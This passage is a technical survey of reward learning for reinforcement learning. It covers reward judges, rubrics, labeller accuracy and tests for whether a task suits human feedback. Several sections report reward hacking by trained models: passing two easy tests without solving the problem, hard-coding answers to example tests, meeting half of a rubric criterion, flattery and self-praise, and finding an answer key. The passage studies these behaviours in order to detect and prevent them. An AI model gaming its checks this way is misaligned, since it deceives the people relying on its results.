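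Outcome judgements have the opposite weakness, because a judge who doesn't look at the steps won't notice if the agent reached the result in an unacceptable way. *OSWorld-Pro* notes that a capable agent may reach the correct final state this way, such as by finding the answer key.

### Why training has moved to automatic checks

Where a program can verify the answer, developers increasingly skip the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward of 1 if its mathematical answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests. One reason to do this is to save money. Judging the 1,019 runs in *OSReward* with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, so a million verdicts would cost nearly $100,000. Another reason, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that a learned reward model, unlike a rule,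 needs updating as the policy improves. The survey also recommends supervised fine-tuning first when the model almost never gets the answer right.

An automatic check works only as far as it covers what people want. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the check was two easy tests, and the policy learned to pass them without solving the problem. Rules for checking agents can also miss real successes. The official rules in *AgentRewardBench* were right about 83.8% of the runs they accepted, which beats every model judge in that study, but they accepted only 55.9% of the real successes. A rule may also go out of date. For example, if a task asks who runs a company, the stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints someone new.

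A good judge can train agents as well as rules can. Wan and colleagues trained two agents in three kinds of computer environment, once with the official rules as the reward and once with SeekJudge. On new tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average, even though the official rules defined success. The standard error was 1.15 points, and each environment had only 12 to 24 tasks for training and testing, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

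Factual accuracy falls between the two cases, because a program can check individual claims but not whether they answer the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several rewards built on such checks. One reward rose as the model added true but irrelevant claims. This filler appeared in about two-fifths of the long replies from each method that produced them. Another reward favoured short replies. Both failures resemble the robot arm that earned reward by spinning, since training changed a feature that was easier to change than the truth of the answers.

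### Rubrics and help for labellers

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, many developers now use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets. This replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones, which should be easier to make and to audit.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of failure, errors in applying the rubric and omissions from the rubric. Policies were trained on medical and scientific questions, and three strong models from different developers judged the results. When a weak model had marked the answers during training, most of the apparent improvement disappeared under the stronger judges. The policy had learned, for example, to satisfy half of a two-part criterion or to hint at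 something the rubric required it to state. Stronger markers reduced this problem but couldn't fix omissions from the rubric. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but the original model when they didn't.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies turn to flattery, self-praise and long-windedness in those gaps. Judges can also depart from the rubric. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a judge compared two research reports. One was short and cited the official specification. The other was four times as long, full of headings and diagrams, and took its key figure from a single blog. The judge based its decision entirely on structure. Judging by standards other than the rubric's was the most common failure in the benchmark, and it occurred whichever model was the judge.

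Better rubrics help. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improved its criteria by testing them on pairs of replies, and three policies trained with them on everyday prompts also got better at difficult healthcare conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for that test, so the gain doesn't come only from satisfying the training rubric. But the test also relies on a rubric, so it would not reveal a fault that neither set of criteria mentions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a less demanding method, removing a random part of the rubric at every training step so that no fixed template reliably earns the full reward. This makes the known criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one.

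The alternative is to help people judge better. Wen and colleagues list kinds of AI assistance such as splitting a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and having two models debate it. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle errors that look right, which are the errors we would expect training on human approval to produce. Their programming task would be a good place to start, because the trained policy exploited the fact that evaluators wrote only a few simple tests each, and a model could write harder ones.

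## How can one tell before training whether a task is suitable?

Most of the problems described so far can be seen before a full training run, either in recordings of the starting policy or in how people label those recordings. The tests below are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The later ones involve some training, but much less than a full run.

### What the starting policy already does

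The quickest test is to have one person spend an afternoon comparing a few hundred pairs of clips from the starting policy, marking a winner only if one clip is clearly better. If 5% of pairs have a winner, 1,000 comparisons will produce about 50 preferences. Solving $2q(1-q) = 0.05$ then gives $q$, the share of clips that contain something worth rewarding, as about 2.6%.

The clips must come from the policy that the developer plans to train, because pairs that compare an expert with a beginner are much easier to judge. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that predicts robot rewards from images. The model was trained on both expert and random behaviour, but it was much worse at ranking the random behaviour, where the true rewards differ very little. People face the same small differences when they compare clips of random behaviour, and an agent that starts from scratch depends on those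 comparisons.

If nearly every random pair is a tie but the rest of the recordings contain rewarding events, choosing clips more carefully may be enough. If the rest contain no such events, the task needs demonstrations or a better starting policy.

The developer should also count how often the starting policy succeeds. If none of $n$ attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$, so 300 failures in a row show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Whether 1% is enough depends on how many attempts the agent makes in training. At that rate, an agent that plays 50,000 episodes succeeds about 500 times, but a real robot that makes 200 attempts succeeds about twice.

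For language models, success rates differ a lot between tasks. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) notes that, without further assumptions, the only way to learn whether a task gives a useful signal is to attempt it. The paper therefore assumes that similar tasks give similar signals, so trying a few from each group is enough. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) scores each task from a short stretch of training:

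$$\text{learnability} = (1-\bar r)\times\max(0,\Delta)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average early reward and $\Delta$ is how much the reward rises. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Early reward | Rise | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Too hard for now | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth training on | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A learned reward also rises when the policy exploits a flaw in it, so the developer should calculate this score from a trusted check of success instead.

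### Testing the labellers

To test labellers, a developer needs some attempts whose outcomes are known for certain. A sensor or a slow review of the full recording can establish the outcomes, or someone can stage the attempts. Labellers then compare pairs of these attempts with the usual cameras and time limits. If they get 70 of 100 pairs right, their true accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%. A test of this size can identify labellers who are guessing, but it can't distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%.

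If labellers judge single attempts as successes or failures, overall accuracy can mislead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with unreliable yes-or-no verdicts and finds that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = (\text{share of successes approved}) - (\text{share of failures approved})$$

Successes become more common if $J$ is positive, and failures come to dominate if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy only drifts. The next table assumes that 5% of attempts succeed.

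| Labeller | Successes approved | Failures approved | $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Makes some mistakes | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 81% |
| Falls for a trick | 60% | 70% | −0.1 | 32% |

The labeller with the highest accuracy is useless for training.

Random errors do fairly little harm as long as $J$ stays well above zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best unit-test score was 0.892 when 5% of the verdicts on both its correct and incorrect programs were wrong. The score was 0.869 with 30% errors and 0.781 with 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. Going from 5% to 30% errors therefore lost only about a fifth of the gain over uninformative verdicts, although nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

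People's errors are rarely random, so the developer should calculate $J$ separately for each kind of failure. A labeller with a good average may still approve every clip in which the gripper hides the object. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar problem in programming, where weak tests pass some wrong programs. The average effect on the trained model stayed within a preset margin, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The undeserved reward was also concentrated on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

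If labellers miss what happened, they need a better view, a sensor or more time. If they do clearly worse than chance, they are probably judging by a different criterion, and clearer instructions will help more.

### Two tasks with 1,000 comparisons each

The share of informative pairs and the labellers' accuracy together give a rough measure of how much useful information a labelling budget will provide. Suppose one robot is learning to wipe a table and another to plug in a cable. A fifth of the wiping robot's early clips show a patch getting clean, which is easy to see. One in a thousand of the cable robot's clips shows the plug going in, and labellers often can't tell whether it is fully seated.

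A label that is right with probability $a$ carries at most

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question that was a toss-up.

| | Wiping a table | Plugging in a cable |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that contain a reward event ($q$) | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Informative pairs among 1,000 | 320 | 2 |
| Labellers' accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Bits per informative pair | 0.71 | 0.12 |
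| Total bits | 228 | 0.24 |

The effects of sparse progress and poor visibility multiply. The cable task has 160 times fewer informative pairs than the wiping task, and each carries a sixth as much information, so the total information is about 960 times smaller. Collecting as much information as in the wiping task would take about 960,000 comparisons, or more than 1,000 hours at four seconds each.

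The same calculation helps to choose a remedy for the cable task.

| Change | Informative pairs | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.24 |
| A second camera raises accuracy to 95% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Demonstrations raise $q$ to 0.05 | 95 | 11 |
| Both | 95 | 68 |

Demonstrations are the better first purchase here, even though the poor view is easier to notice.

These totals are upper limits because they assume every label teaches the reward model something new. Once the model has learned that wiping is good, further labels that confirm it add very little. The totals also leave out ties, which help show what doesn't matter. They don't account for mistakes on ties either. If labellers wrongly pick a winner in 30% of the cable task's 998 tied pairs, they add about 300 false preferences to one or two true ones.

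The sum also treats errors as random, but if people always mistake a plug resting against the socket for one that is plugged in, more labels will only strengthen the mistake. $q$ also changes during training, so a task that starts badly may improve after the first few successes. Nobody knows how many bits a given task needs, so the totals are useful for comparing tasks and remedies but not for predicting success.

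### Looking for loops and irrelevant features

A developer can search for misleading states by listing the states that labellers are likely to approve of, then checking whether the agent could stay in each one, or leave and return, without finishing the task. A script can then act out the suspicious behaviour, such as hovering near the goal, stepping back and forth, or blocking the camera. If labellers prefer these clips to clumsy but genuine attempts, training will probably produce the same behaviour. Clearer instructions, a penalty for retreating or a different camera may fix this.

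A language model can show the suspicious behaviour before training starts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, three unrelated models made the same characteristic mistakes before any training, and the weak tests then rewarded those mistakes. A developer can therefore sample the starting model and look for outputs that earn reward but fail a stricter check. The developer needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

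Rare exploits deserve as much attention as common ones. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems where a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt. At first, most of the programs that did so were ordinary failed solutions and few had hard-coded answers, but training made hard-coded answers dominant. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained on rewards with deliberately added biases began to exploit different biases at very different times. The paper links the timing to how entangled each bias was with the task.

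To check for irrelevant features, the developer lists those the reward model can detect but should ignore, such as colour, speed or length, and counts the labelled pairs in which relying on each one would favour the worse clip. In the spoon-feeding example, the wrong rule would favour the worse clip in about 40 of every 1,000 random pairs. If there are no such pairs for a feature, the developer has to record attempts in which it no longer predicts success, for instance by swapping the colours of two objects.

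### Trial runs

A small run with synthetic labels on a similar task shows whether the learner can use good labels. If it fails, training the same learner on the true reward shows whether the learned reward is at fault. If that run fails too, the problem is in exploration or the algorithm, and better labels won't fix it. Adding the simulated mistakes from *B-Pref* to the synthetic labels then shows how much labelling error the task tolerates.

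The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Catacora Ocana and colleagues cite evidence that success in one hard-exploration task does not indicate success in others. They list nine features that affect learning when rewards are sparse, and several of them make a useful checklist:

- whether the developer can start an episode from any state
- whether the agent can undo its actions
- whether it must retrace its steps, as when it finds a key and returns to a locked door
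- whether irrelevant things move in view
- whether some states end the episode early
- whether the layout changes between episodes

A trial task that differs from the real one on these points may give the wrong answer.

Very small tasks can also reveal faults in the software. Freire and colleagues compare the tasks in *DERAIL* to unit tests. A single trial run is weak evidence, because preference learning reached expert performance in some of their runs and did little better than random in others.

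The most demanding test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new agent on it. In earlier experiments, this exposed errors that did not show up with the original agent. A learned reward that rises while true success stays flat or falls is a bad sign. Using more varied clips, averaging several reward models, or labelling throughout training may help.

A less demanding substitute is to check how well the learned reward matches the true one on a set of recordings. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distances for this, including EPIC and the later STARC family. A small EPIC distance limits how much worse the resulting policy can be, while STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead measures how similarly the two rewards rank many attempts, because training a policy in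 its environments would be impractical. Its stated aim is a reward that ranks attempts correctly, not one that can train a policy. Both methods need a true reward, and Tien and colleagues' results show that a good match on labelled behaviour may not last once the policy changes.

### Would a meaningless reward do as well?

A trial run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the learned reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on standard datasets for offline learning. They replaced every reward with the same constant, or with zero, and trained the usual algorithms. The table gives average scores over three runs of one algorithm.

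| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random actions | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

The constant reward did better than the true reward on the expert recordings. Neither score is good, since the same algorithm reached 4,096 on HalfCheetah from recordings of a medium-quality policy. The result shows only that the reward made no useful difference. But in the maze, agents with a meaningless reward did worse than a random policy.

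This control changes how impressive a learned reward looks. The next table rescales some of the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. The learned rewards come from synthetic comparisons.

| Recordings | Learned reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 94 | 104 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 103 | 97 |
| Maze2D, small maze | 94 | 13 |
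| Maze2D, medium maze | 86 | −16 |

Only the two mazes provide evidence that the comparisons taught the agent anything. In the medium maze, real labels from six people also taught the agent its goal, and the best version of the method scored 123, close to the 135 scored with the true reward. For their main tests, Shin and colleagues kept only the 5 of 17 sets of recordings on which performance fell by at least roughly 20% when the reward was uninformative.

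*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains why meaningless rewards can work. Offline policies stay close to the recordings, so a policy trained on recordings that stop whenever the robot falls will learn not to fall, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on zero, random or sign-reversed rewards. Agents with wrong rewards often did well when the recordings came from experts or when longer recordings showed better behaviour. They usually did worse than agents with the true reward when the recordings came from many different policies.

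Li and colleagues propose a score for how much the recordings help by themselves:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return among the agents with wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and that agent earns 80, the score is 5. If it earns 20, the score is 1.25, and the task is a much better test of a reward.

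Language models need the same control. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, training on random or incorrect rewards produced large gains in mathematics for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but smaller ones for OLMo2 and Llama 3. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to memorised benchmark problems, and finds that only correct rewards helped consistently on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on a benchmark free of leaked problems, accuracy rose slightly, and on the same questions, whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

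*Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes the memorisation account. It finds that misleading rewards seem to work where a model can already solve the task within several tries, even on problems that had not leaked. On either account, the model had the ability before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to measure existing ability. Before crediting human feedback with a gain, a developer should therefore train a second model on random rewards and test both models on new problems.

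### Endings that give away the goal

The condition that ends an episode can also reveal the goal. If an episode stops when a robot falls over, an agent that earns +1 for every step will learn to stay upright, even though that reward contains no information about what people want. A reward of −1 for every step teaches the agent to end the episode quickly, as in the earlier maze example.

Freire and colleagues built two tasks to detect this effect. In both, the agent can move between two states until ten steps have passed, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two versions of the imitation algorithm GAIL matched the expert when steps earned +1 but did worse than random when they earned −1. A third version did the opposite.

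Preference learning scored anywhere from random to expert level on these tasks. All clips of equal length have the same total reward, so comparing them provides no information. The agent therefore follows the arbitrary reward its network started with, and if that reward is positive, it prolongs the episode. A developer who tried only one of the tasks a few times could easily conclude that the method works.

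The early Atari studies removed this source of information by hiding the ends of episodes. In the early robot tasks, a penalty for leaving the permitted range replaced the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell. These changes make the test fairer but can make the task harder, as happened in Seaquest.

To check whether episode endings leak information about the task's goal, a developer can train one agent with a reward of +1 at every step and another with −1 at every step, while letting episodes end as usual. If either agent does well at the task, episodes should have a fixed length, or the agent should not see where they end.

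### Warning signs and remedies

| Property | Measurement | Provisional warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse progress | Share of early pairs with a clear winner | Below 5% | Choose clips better, or ask about partial progress |
| Hard exploration | Successes expected from the starting policy during the planned run | Fewer than 10 | Demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning or exploration bonuses |
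| Misleading intermediate states | Choices between staged loops and genuine attempts | Labellers often prefer the loop | Penalise retreats, or judge outcomes |
| Success that is hard to see | Accuracy on known outcomes, for each kind of failure | Below 75%, or a failure approved as often as success | More cameras, sensors or time |
| Irrelevant features that correlate with success | Pairs in which the feature points to the worse clip | Fewer than 1% | Record attempts that separate the two |
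| Any of these, hidden by an easy test | Score with a constant reward | Less than 20% below the true reward | More varied recordings, or episodes of fixed length |

These thresholds are rough. The 75% figure comes from an experiment with four people, and Shin and colleagues chose 20% to leave room for improvement. The others are judgements based on the arithmetic, and a developer with a large labelling budget could accept worse values.

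A remedy for one property can make another worse. Demonstrations make rewarding events more common, but if they all follow one route, they also make irrelevant features harder to separate from success. Longer clips contain more events but may be harder to judge. In the cable task, suppose the second camera has raised accuracy to 95%. Clips ten times as long would raise the number of informative pairs from 2 to about 20, but if accuracy fell back to 70%, the total information would rise only from 1.4 to 2.3 bits. The developer should repeat the quick tests after each change.

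### How far is prediction justified?

No published study seems to have measured these properties before training, used them to predict which tasks would fail with rewards learned from human feedback, and checked the predictions on new tasks. The tests are based on plausible mechanisms, but researchers worked out most of those mechanisms after seeing failures.

Related research is only partly encouraging. Laidlaw and colleagues studied whether an agent can play perfectly by relying on the results of random play. This property matched PPO's success or failure in 75% of their tasks, while always predicting success would have been right in 61%. But they discovered the property by studying those same tasks, and their agents trained on the true reward rather than a reward learned from human feedback.

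SimHack is the closest attempt to predict failure before a run. It uses a few small runs to estimate how often a model cheats on each problem and how cheating on one problem spreads to others, then simulates larger runs. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict when cheating would reach half of a 4-billion-parameter model's outputs. Across eight new training set-ups, the typical error was 11.3%, and the predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate because repeated runs vary so much.

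These results are impressive, but the new set-ups drew on the same pool of programming problems, and the rewards came from a program rather than people. The experiments also cast some doubt on screening tasks by the model's starting behaviour, because cheating did not always take over sooner when it was more common at the start. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each. Failure therefore depends partly on the training set-up, and a task that passes every test can still fail under a different set-up.

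Predictions for new kinds of task are much weaker. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tried to predict how hard 5,230 tasks would be for AI agents from their descriptions and other information available before any attempt. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen. If difficulty is normally distributed, the predictor ranked about 64% of task pairs correctly in the first case and 58% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

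Krsteski and Meyer also show that a predictor can score well without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. A common measure is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a failed one. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached 0.715 on this measure, because it accounted for which agents were strong. A study of reward learning that pooled several methods could have the same problem.

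The choice of benchmarks makes this harder to check. *B-Pref* uses dense rewards and direct measurements of the robot's body instead of images, because sparse rewards and images bring additional problems. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out tasks with the properties most likely to cause failure. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is a partial exception, since it uses real-time human feedback on three visual tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan far ahead. Combining several people's feedback gave the best results and, on the more complex tasks, beat rewards designed by experts. Three tasks are too few to show which properties matter, but they show that a task can have several warning signs and still be learnable.

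A direct test of the screening method could be fairly small. Researchers could choose 30 new tasks, publish a prediction for each, and then train separate agents on human labels, the true reward and a constant reward. Suppose they predict failure for 15 tasks and 12 of those fail, while only 3 of the other 15 do. If the predictions were no better than chance, a result at least this good would occur about once in 700 tries.
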